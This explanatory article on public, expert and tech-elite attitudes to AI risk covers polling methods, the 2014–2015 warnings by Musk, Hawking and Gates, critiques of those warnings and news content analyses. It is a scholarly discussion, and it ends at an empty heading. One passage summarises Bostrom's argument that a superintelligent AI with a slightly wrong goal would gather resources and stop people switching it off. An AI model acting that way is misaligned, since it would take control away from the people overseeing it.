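# Public and elite attitudes toward AI risk, and the part wealthy technology figures play in the debate

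## Who the public and the technology elite are, and how their views are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people used to think needed a human mind, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. People have argued publicly about its dangers since the mid-2010s, and pollsters have asked ordinary citizens and specialists what they fear from it. Some of the most outspoken people in the debate are very rich founders of technology companies and their investors. Do the rich people and experts closest to AI fear the same things as everyone else, and does it matter if they do not?

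The technology elite's views could matter because its members have money and airtime. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021), a study of how the technology rich see the world, cites research which found that American politicians respond closely to the wealthy people who pay for their campaigns and take no discernible notice of much of the electorate. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists have a great deal of power to shape the debate on AI, which it calls "discursive power", while the public hears little from the people who do the research.

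Critics go further and argue that what the technology elite says about AI risk, whether alarmed or reassuring, reflects its own position or gain. Some accuse companies of lobbying for rules that will keep out their rivals. Others make the milder suggestion that very rich people overlook dangers that would never affect them.

### The three groups

The technology elite consists of founders, chief executives, large investors and major donors whose wealth comes from technology companies. This small group is hard to survey. Brockmann and colleagues approached all 100 people on a 2017 Forbes magazine list of the richest people in technology and got one face-to-face interview. They then used software to count the words in material these people had already published: 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had a verified English-language Twitter account, the mission statements of 60 private foundations, and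 the letters of 17 who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by the very rich to give away at least half their wealth. The study was about merit, philanthropy and democracy rather than AI, but anyone studying what billionaires think about AI faces the same problem of access. Public statements contain only what people chose to say, when and to whom they chose to say it, and the tweets in this study covered only 30 of the 100 people.

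Less prominent founders are easier to reach. Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a political survey of more than 600 of them. In an academic paper on technology entrepreneurs, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) argue that economic elites in one industry can share political leanings that set them apart from elites in other industries. A poll of wealthy Americans in general is therefore a poor guide to technology founders' views.

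Members of the technology elite disagree about AI risk. Some warn that AI could end humanity, and they fund research to prevent that. Others, with just as much money at stake, dismiss the warnings as fantasy or as a sales pitch. Claims about what "tech billionaires" believe are usually based on a few outspoken people.

AI experts are people who research or build AI for a living. Most are neither rich nor famous. No register of them exists, so each survey has to decide who counts. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, extracted the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers on a preprint server (a website where researchers post papers before journals review them). In the summer of 2024 they invited a random sample of 99,516 of these people and received 4,260 usable responses, about one for every 23 invitations. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations,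 and the sample also included people from other sciences who only apply AI tools. A survey that recruited through company payrolls would have reached a rather different group.

In most polls relevant to this debate, the general public means the adults of one country, usually the United States. This technically includes the other two groups, but they are so small that a national sample of about a thousand people will contain few AI researchers and almost certainly no billionaires.

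### What the groups can disagree about

Two groups can differ in how worried they are about AI, what they worry about, how fast they expect it to advance, and what they want done. Views on one of these questions don't reliably predict views on the others. For example, a founder may expect machines to outdo people at every job within three years and be delighted by the prospect. A retired teacher may want tougher laws against scams that use cloned voices without expecting AI to advance anything like that far.

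Poll headlines tend to blur these differences. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a survey from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% said so. People can think the present pace is too fast without making any forecast, whether because they fear for their jobs, fear for the species or are weary of new software. Researchers' views don't fit a simple pattern either. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, was inevitable. Those who said yes were more likely than the rest to name existential risk or loss of control as their chief worry, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

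Debates over which AI risks deserve the most attention often set existential risk against immediate harms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a world in which people survive but machines, or whoever controls them, make every important decision and nobody can ever reverse this. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers used much the same definition in its question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Immediate harms are those AI causes now or will cause soon, such as bias, misinformation, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs.

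Existential risk overlaps with other concerns about AI, so survey results depend on how researchers separate them. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted free-text answers into about fifty categories, with separate ones for "existential risk", "alignment and control" (whether AI systems do what people want and stay under their command) and "disempowerment". Their finding that about 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk includes only the first of these. A researcher who most feared humanity slowly losing control of its own affairs could easily have been placed in one of the other two.

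Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to emphasize, and therefore which causes and remedies to suggest. Without saying anything false, an article can make speed look sensible by presenting AI as a race with a foreign rival, or make inspection look sensible by presenting the same systems as untested products. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects people's votes or actions. People can report a good deal of worry about an issue that they rarely think about and that has little effect on what they do.

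### Who answers a poll

A probability sample is a group of people drawn at random from a known population, so its results can stand for that population within a stated margin of error. For its July poll, Gallup (2026) dialled random landline and mobile numbers and interviewed 1,200 adults. When a landline served a whole household, the interviewer asked for the person with the next birthday, so that people who usually answer the phone would not be over-represented. Gallup then weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, education, region and several other traits, and reported a margin of error of plus or minus four percentage points.

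An opt-in panel consists of people who chose to sign up, perhaps after clicking a banner advertisement, and often for money or other rewards. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compares five American surveys on AI and leaves out every opt-in poll. An endnote cites what he calls an appalling example, an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, put the same question to a panel it had recruited by post from randomly selected addresses, the figure was 3%.

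Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) attributes errors of this kind to "bogus respondents", who click through a questionnaire as fast as they can to collect the reward. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents who said they were under 30 also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Such people do most damage to estimates of rare opinions. Suppose a tenth of a panel answers yes-or-no questions at random, so that half of that tenth says yes to any question. A belief that 3% of the sincere respondents hold will then appear to have 7.7% support (nine-tenths of 3, plus a tenth of 50), while a belief that 50% hold will still come out at 50%. This may be part of the reason why opt-in polls can predict elections about as well as other kinds, as Pew grants they can. But estimates of more common views can also be far off. The poll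 with the Holocaust question had 48% of young adults opposing legal abortion, against 23% on Pew's panel. In polls about AI, small percentages from opt-in panels deserve the most suspicion, especially those for young people.

Surveys of AI experts fit neither type well. O'Donovan and colleagues picked their invitees at random, but the vast majority did not reply. The researchers assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer, and selecting invitees carefully cannot correct for that.

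### What the question does to the answer

A survey with a perfect sample can still mislead if its questions steer people. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans said they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support for the same action fell to 43%. Framing can also affect answers about AI if a question mentions cancer research, Chinese competition or deepfakes. Agree-or-disagree questions have a further flaw, since some respondents, particularly those with less education or information, tend to agree with any statement they hear.

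The share of people who give a positive answer also depends on whether the question offers a middle option. In one of the 2026 surveys that Roser compares, Pew asked whether AI made people more excited or more concerned, and 37% chose an option in between, while only 9% chose the positive answer. A Quinnipiac University question set "more good" against "more harm", and 34% chose "more good". The two questions differ in other ways, so the middle option may not account for all of the gap. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys in Roser's comparison, which makes that ordering a safer finding than any single percentage.

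Prompted survey questions name a possible answer, while unprompted ones leave people to supply their own. This distinction causes more trouble than any other in the debate over AI risk. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it. When there was no list, 35% named it, and 43% gave answers that were not among those five options.

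Open-ended and direct questions about AI risk can produce very different results, as an invented poll illustrates. An interviewer asks 1,000 adults, "What one thing worries you most about AI?" Thirty of them, or 3%, say human extinction. The rest say scams, jobs, fake videos or the effect on their children's homework. Ten minutes later, the interviewer asks the same people, "How concerned are you that AI could one day cause human extinction?" This time 700, or 70%, answer "somewhat" or "very".

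People can give both answers without lying or changing their minds. If the original thirty are among the 700, the other 670 are concerned about extinction but more concerned about something else. A bookkeeper, for example, might rate her fear of extinction at five out of ten and her fear of losing her job at eight. She would count in the 70% but not in the 3%. The prompted question lets people express concern about any number of things, while the open question allows each person only one answer. The 3% could even fall to 1% without anyone becoming less worried about extinction, if a wave of layoffs led more people to name jobs as their top concern. Prompting also has its own effect, because some of the 700 may never have thought about extinction until the interviewer raised it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. The open question has to come first so that the interviewer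 doesn't suggest extinction as an answer.

It would therefore be wrong to report that 70% of people fear extinction above all, or that 97% are untroubled by it. The 3% figure is more useful to a campaign manager choosing an election theme. The 70% figure is a better, though still rough, guide to whether people would object to a law meant to reduce the risk. Neither figure measures how likely people think extinction is.

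Real polls show a similar spread. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list of options. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, the nearest category to AI, even though people could give more than one answer. In the same month, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The comparison is inexact because Gallup's question is about the country, not AI, and a person who expects AI to take their job may have said "unemployment". Still, AI plainly had low salience for most Americans, while most would have expressed concern about it if asked. Salience can change greatly with events. Economic problems of all kinds accounted for 31% in the September 2026 table, but 86% in February 2009, during the financial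 crisis.

Comparisons between the public and experts are most likely to mislead when one group's answers were prompted and the other's were not. Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% of Americans and the 3% of researchers in the London survey could come from the form of the question. Comparing answers in people's own words is fairer, but it still takes care. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 17% of that group, or about one adult in ten, explained their view by doubting people's ability to control AI. The "control" category was also broad. The man Pew quotes to illustrate it was worried that society would be too slow to regulate.

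## The warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates in 2014 and 2015

Much of the dispute over whose fears about AI should be taken seriously goes back to the period between July 2014 and December 2015. A philosopher's book about machines smarter than people reached some very famous readers then. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates each said publicly that such machines could threaten humanity, and Musk began spending money on the problem.

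In early August 2014 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book is by Nick Bostrom, then a professor at Oxford, who uses its title to mean any intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field. Bostrom argues, roughly, that a machine about as capable as a person could help to design a better one, so machines might go quickly from human level to far above it. Such a machine wouldn't necessarily have good intentions, because nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. Most goals, even one as silly as making as many paperclips as possible, would give it reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. A machine much more capable than its makers, with a goal slightly different from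 the one they meant, could therefore displace humanity without any malice.

### Three answers to three questions

On 24 October 2014, at the centenary celebrations of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an audience member asked Musk about AI. Musk guessed that it was humanity's biggest existential threat and said "we are summoning the demon". The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* includes his explanation that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. Live Science's *Elon Musk*, a news report of the event, adds that he was "increasingly inclined to think" that governments should oversee AI, perhaps internationally. He said this fourteen months before he helped to found an AI laboratory, which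 is relevant to the later charge that companies ask for regulation to shut out rivals.

Hawking, a physicist who could not speak because of motor neurone disease, gave his warning on 2 December while showing the BBC a new system that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that, when asked about the system, he said full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. Walsh (2015), an AI professor, found it ironic that Hawking said this while welcoming smarter software. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter granted that nobody could know whether a machine smarter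 than people would help, ignore or destroy them.

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was the last of the three to speak and the calmest. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates his comments to 28 January 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* prints his full reply to a user who asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well". A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. In the same session he promoted a Microsoft project to build a personal software assistant.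 Views within his former company differed. The Week's *Bill Gates* notes that a few days earlier Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, had said he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed great risks.

All three men were answering somebody else's question, and the Reddit user's question already contained the words "existential threat". Gates cited Musk. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom all sat on the advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, according to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015*. The three warnings were therefore not fully independent judgments. Only Musk and Gates belonged to the technology elite. Hawking was neither a technology magnate nor an AI expert, so his warning was not motivated by a stake in an AI company.

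### The letter, the gift and OpenAI

From 2 to 4 January 2015, the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, lists Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the attendees. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter that followed, according to the *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

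The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild compared with the talk of demons in newspapers. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and never mentions extinction. This mildness helps to explain who signed it, and signing did not necessarily mean sharing Musk's fears. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, along with Horvitz, the founders of the laboratory DeepMind and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute, also signed. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites a talk he gave in November 2016 called "Artificial Intelligence will empower us, not exterminate us".

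Musk nevertheless relied on the signatories' authority when he gave the institute $10 million for research on 15 January. Leading researchers were saying that AI safety was important, he explained, and "I agree with them" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as law, ethics and economics. That summer the institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million, as it announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker funded by a co-founder of Facebook, contributed $1,186,000 of this, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015).

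A far larger pledge came on 11 December, when a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (announcement quoted in Fortune, 2015). Its co-chairs were Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. The text that the Future of Life Institute (2015) reposted lists nine funders who together had "committed $1 billion", including the two co-chairs, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, and Amazon's cloud business. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

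Musk, who had likened developing AI to summoning a demon, became co-chair of OpenAI, an organisation that meant to build advanced AI. Sympathetic readers could see this as consistent with his warning, since someone who thinks a dangerous technology is coming may want careful people to build it first, while suspicious readers could see a businessman using a fear he had helped to spread to justify his own project.

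### Whether the warnings changed what people feared

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied how the public came to connect AI with danger. They used an older theory, the social amplification of risk, which holds that most people learn of a hazard from others rather than from direct experience. Journalists, officials and experts pass the news on, and each can make the danger sound larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new rules, lost trust or new institutions.

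The two researchers collected Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to mention AI and risk together in significant amounts. They found that people mostly associated AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk appeared at MIT and Hawking gave his interview. They conclude that the public statements of experts, "instead of actual disasters", had moved opinion until then, and they count the new companies and institutes of the period among the effects. The term "experts" is loose here, since the timing suggests Musk and Hawking, neither of whom researched AI for a living.

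Part of this conclusion was bound to hold. No AI system had come near to ending humanity, so no incident could have introduced the idea, and people could only have got it from other people or from films. The emphasis on existential risk is more informative, because computers had already done other kinds of damage in public. On 6 May 2010, for instance, automated trading contributed to a plunge in American share prices that lasted minutes. Twitter users still did not come to see AI risk as mainly a matter of such accidents.

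The evidence about cause is weaker. The famous remarks may have contributed to the rise that followed them, but Bostrom's book had come out a few months earlier, and AI was improving quickly. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing how the message spread would take a further study to reconstruct the network of people who passed it on. Twitter users are also a poor sample of the public, and a person can share a joke about killer robots without being worried about them. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles and found that fear of losing control of AI had grown "in recent years", while overall discussion had risen sharply since 2009. These findings could fit either a jump in late 2014 or a slower climb that began before the three men spoke. Krakovna (2015), writing for the Future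 of Life Institute in May, complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates and asked what AI researchers thought.

A poll taken soon after the warnings gives a better idea of how ordinary people felt. Between 30 March and 2 April 2015, Monmouth University telephoned a random sample of 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question with 805 adults in late January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT.

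| Answer | Spring 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Don't know (volunteered) | 1% | 0% |

In 2015, 44% were at least somewhat worried and 55% were not. By 2023, 55% were worried and 44% were not. Sampling error can't explain a rise this large, even with the wide margin of 5.7 points that Monmouth gives for the second poll. The level of worry is less certain than the change, because the question was prompted and came late in the interview, after interviewers had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack.

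Monmouth had not asked a similar question before the warnings, so the 44% can't be compared with an earlier figure. The poll does allow an indirect test. If news reports of Musk and Hawking had frightened people, those who followed AI news should have been more worried than those who didn't, but 44% of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, against 47% of those who had heard nothing at all. The test is rough because only about 120 people had heard a lot, and they were more often college graduates, who worried less in general, so education could have masked an effect of the news. The later poll is consistent with this result. Between 2015 and 2023, the share of adults under 35 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45%, the largest increase of any age group, but the share who were worried rose by only about four points, compared with about twelve among people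 aged 55 and over.

General pessimism about AI predated these warnings and came largely from other concerns. When a polling firm asked Americans in 1987 what AI computers would do to society, 39% expected more harm than good. Monmouth asked the same question and got 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015. More people worried about jobs than about extinction, and 72% in 2015 thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy.

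### What the critics thought the fear revealed

Kate Crawford, a technology scholar then at Microsoft's research arm, made the best-known early version of the interest critique in "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", an essay published in *The New York Times* in June 2016. She begins with harms that had already happened. A news investigation had found that software used in American courts to predict reoffending wrongly marked black defendants as likely future criminals about twice as often as white ones. Google's photo service had labelled black people as gorillas, and a study had found that Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than it showed men. Crawford then argues that the loudest voices on superintelligence belong to "affluent white men", whom such systems seldom hurt, and that perhaps the worst threat they can imagine is a machine that outranks them.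 Because these men attract funding and conferences, she argues, their fears get attention before the harms AI already does to other people.

The harms were real, and Crawford was right about who was loudest. Her suggestion that wealth led to the fear is a guess about psychology, as she acknowledged with "perhaps". It fits Gates badly, since by 2015 he had spent billions of dollars on fighting diseases that mostly kill poor children. It doesn't fit the Monmouth poll well either. In 2015, 28% of college graduates were worried about humanity's existence, against 54% of people with no more than a high school education. If dread of superhuman machines were a luxury of people with little else to fear, the graduates should have been more worried. But Crawford was writing about whose worries get attention, which a poll of the public cannot test, and her argument could hold even if every class shared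 the fear.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different argument in "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear", an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. He starts from Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth's whole surface with strawberry fields. The AI pursues its goal at any cost without questioning it. Chiang thinks a truly intelligent being would have the insight to question its goal. He argues that technologists got the idea of a brilliant mind without this insight from their own companies, which pursue growth and market share the same way. In his view, they have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image", and the runaway machines that need restraining now are corporations.

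Bostrom's book contains a reply to the middle of this argument. A machine might understand that people wanted something other than strawberries and still have no reason to care, because understanding a wish is different from sharing it. Chiang's comparison can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Companies are made up of people with consciences and are subject to laws. If they can still pursue a crude target until it does great harm, that seems a reason to worry more about powerful software with a crude target and no conscience.

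Both essays explain where a belief came from, but inferring from its origin whether it is true is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A landowner may object to a factory next door only because he cares about the price of his house, and the smoke may still be poisonous. Whether a superhuman machine could escape human control depends on how such machines work, and Musk's wealth is not evidence either way. Motive matters more when people have only someone's word to go on. A newspaper reader who believed in the danger only because Musk and Gates did had good reason to ask what they stood to gain, while someone who had worked through Bostrom's argument could check its steps instead.

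The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about attention. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. They urge readers to ask who controls the most widespread stories and who gains from them, and suggest that this may often be the same person: "consider Zuckerberg or Musk". They acknowledge that their evidence is what scholars believe the common stories to be, not a measurement of the stories themselves. They also don't explain what Musk would gain by calling AI dangerous. Alongside his warnings in 2015, he gave $10 million and asked for government oversight. He also gained considerable publicity and a leading place in a new laboratory, and how to weigh those gains against the cost is a matter of judgment.

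### The complaint from the industry's side

Others in technology thought the warnings would hold the industry back, whereas Crawford and Chiang thought they served the powerful. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People would have to reach Mars, settle it and multiply before crowding became a problem, and by then they would know far more about the planet. By this reasoning, early work on superintelligence is wasted even if the danger is real.

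The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, ridiculed the warnings. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. It singled out Musk, who built electric cars and rockets, and Hawking, who spoke through a computer. Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that the country needed faster AI development to raise productivity and wages, and that frightening the public would hinder it.

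Anyone who discounts Musk's alarm because of his interests has to treat this reassurance the same way, since Baidu was selling AI and the foundation took the industry's money. Ng's comparison still deserves an answer on its merits. Price (2024) gives the usual one in *Big bang, low bar*, though as a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre he isn't neutral either. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to keep watch, but it doesn't show that research done in 2015 would be useful decades later, which is what Ng's joke questioned. Ng's comparison, in turn, depends on people getting plenty of warning before the planet filled up.

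## What studies of news coverage found about AI risk and its sources

Critics of AI news coverage often say that it is full of doom and that technology executives supply it. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 thought the usual stories swung between threats and miracle cures. In nearly every case they blamed the media, science fiction writers or big technology companies. These were impressions, but other researchers have gone through the articles and counted. The complaint could be wrong because extinction comes up in few stories, even if it fills the headlines, or because the people warning of it are mostly professors.

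### How a content analysis works

Content analysis is the systematic counting of what texts contain. Researchers first choose outlets and dates, then search for words such as "artificial intelligence". The choice of outlets affects the result. Many studies of AI news have drawn mainly on *The New York Times*. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted to study the news most people read, so they took the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the *Times*.

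The next step is coding, or deciding which labels fit each text. Some researchers start with a fixed list of labels, while others draw up the list as they read. The second approach can catch themes nobody expected, but each team ends up with its own labels, so their percentages are hard to compare. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, tries to solve this with four broad headings, such as "newness" and "evaluation", under which any team can sort the frames it finds.

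If two coders would label the same story differently, the counts mean little. Researchers therefore have two people label a sample without consulting each other. The plain percentage on which they agree can be flattering when the topic is rare. Suppose each coder marks 5 stories out of 100 as mentioning extinction, but they have only one of those stories in common. They agree on 92 stories, because neither marked the other 91, and yet they hardly agree at all about which stories mention extinction. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for this:

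α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two coders disagree on 8% of stories. If they had marked stories at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 9.5%, so alpha is only about 0.16, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

When software codes news coverage, researchers compare its labels with a person's. Precision is the share of the software's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. Low precision inflates a count and low recall shrinks it.

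### Three decades of one newspaper

Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had played down the dangers of AI in 2015, wrote *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* with Ethan Fast. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published since 1986 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers rated how hopeful each paragraph was and marked any specific hopes or fears it expressed.

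Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The fear that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988. The fear of losing control of AI grew, and by the end of the period its share of AI articles was more than three times its 1980s level.

That rise is based on few cases. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year, and a case counted if just one of three workers ticked it. When the researchers checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases. The workers also agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. If seven articles in ten were optimistic, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 58% of the time. Optimistic articles' lead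 of two or three to one is probably too large to be explained by this disagreement, but small changes in mood from year to year are weak evidence.

### More danger after ChatGPT

Most other studies of the period before ChatGPT also found coverage favourable on the whole. Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. They studied 5,846 articles from 18 sites in the United States, Britain and India, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*.

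They used software to tag 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", which are standard types of situation with roles to fill. If a sentence says that artists are warning against AI-generated images, the word "warning" triggers the "warning" frame, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. Semantic frames are narrower than framing in the sense of what a whole article emphasises. The team then picked out by hand the frames that had to do with danger and related matters such as crime, weapons and deception.

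Before the release, 37.7% of articles contained at least one danger frame, and afterwards 44.8% did. Part of this increase may be because the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8, so there were more sentences in which a danger frame could appear. Danger frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all the frames in the sentences, an increase of about a quarter that the higher number of mentions doesn't explain.

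The volume of AI news grew far more than the share that used danger language. The sites published 132 of the collected articles a month before the release and 842 a month after it. By these figures, the number of articles with danger language rose from about 300 in the six months before the release to about 2,260 in the six months after. People who noticed a surge of alarming stories about AI in the spring of 2023 were right, but the number of articles without such language had also grown more than fivefold.

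A danger frame can appear in a sentence about AI catching criminals, so two members of the team read 400 of the sentences, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The growth came mainly from misuse that readers might encounter themselves, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats, such as unspecified "AI risks", roughly doubled to between 28% and 31%. Some of these writers may have had extinction in mind, but it isn't clear from the text.

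### How many stories mention extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides a more direct count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to identify negative effects of AI in the articles, summarise each effect and sort the summaries by type. The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles.

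| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election disinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, bias, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, toxic speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
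| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, water use |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several risks. Existential risk came fifth of the six, appearing in roughly 1,180 articles, about one in fourteen of those that reported any harm and under 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. The category covers extinction but also wars and cyber conflicts that might follow if people lost control of AI.

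Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. GPT-4o put about 15% of the same summaries into plainly wrong categories, and the researchers kept only the six of their twelve categories in which it found at least 70% of the true cases. Even if GPT-4o missed three in ten stories about existential risk and wrongly included none, their share would be only about 10%. The error would have to be much larger for existential risk to dominate the news. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists paid more attention to tangible present harms than to public figures' warnings about superintelligence.

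The researchers could not read articles behind paywalls and did not include articles in other languages, so the result may not hold for subscription newspapers or for the press in countries such as Brazil or Japan. Within the sample, existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European articles about harms and 6.7% of the North American ones. Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-leaning raised it more often than those it rates as left-leaning (9.1% versus 6.8%).

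A second paper by the same three researchers used the same news database and dates, so it is not independent confirmation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories that other researchers had drawn up. GPT-4o did this task much better. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks. British outlets covered misuse slightly more often, in 38.0% of articles compared with 36.8% for socioeconomic and environmental harms.

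This second ranking puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", which came up in 20.0% of the American articles. The category also includes problems such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. American outlets on the left wrote more about that kind of unreliability, while those on the right wrote more about AI wiping out humanity or escaping human control.

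Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets also made nearly opposite complaints about "AI bias", a disagreement that the combined totals hide. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets' stories included a Google model that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots that supposedly favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

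### How prominent the warnings were

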